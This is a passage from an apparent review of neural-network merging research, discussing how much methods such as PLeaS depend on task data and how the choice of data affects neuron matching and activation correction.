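The best results with different starts and tasks all require data. Nasery and colleagues tested whether it has to come from the specialists' own tasks by running PLeaS on ImageNet images instead. Accuracy fell by less than a point on DomainNet and by less than four points on the tasks with different labels. This suggests that merging may be possible for people who have the networks but not their training data. However, according to an appendix, the researchers reset the normalization statistics for all methods using images from the actual tasks. If that included the ImageNet version, the test still used some task data.

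This detail could matter, because the choice of data may affect the statistics most. *The Role of Data in Model Merging* (Iyer and Lobacheva, 2026) varied the amount and difficulty of the data used to match neurons and to correct activations. Poor choices made merged networks up to twice as bad as the best ones, mainly through the correction of activations, and unbalanced samples consistently gave wrong estimates of the statistics. Yamada and colleagues' large gains came instead from using data to choose the neuron order. The two findings need not conflict, since weight matching already finds a good order when two networks share a task, but a poor one when their tasks are far apart.
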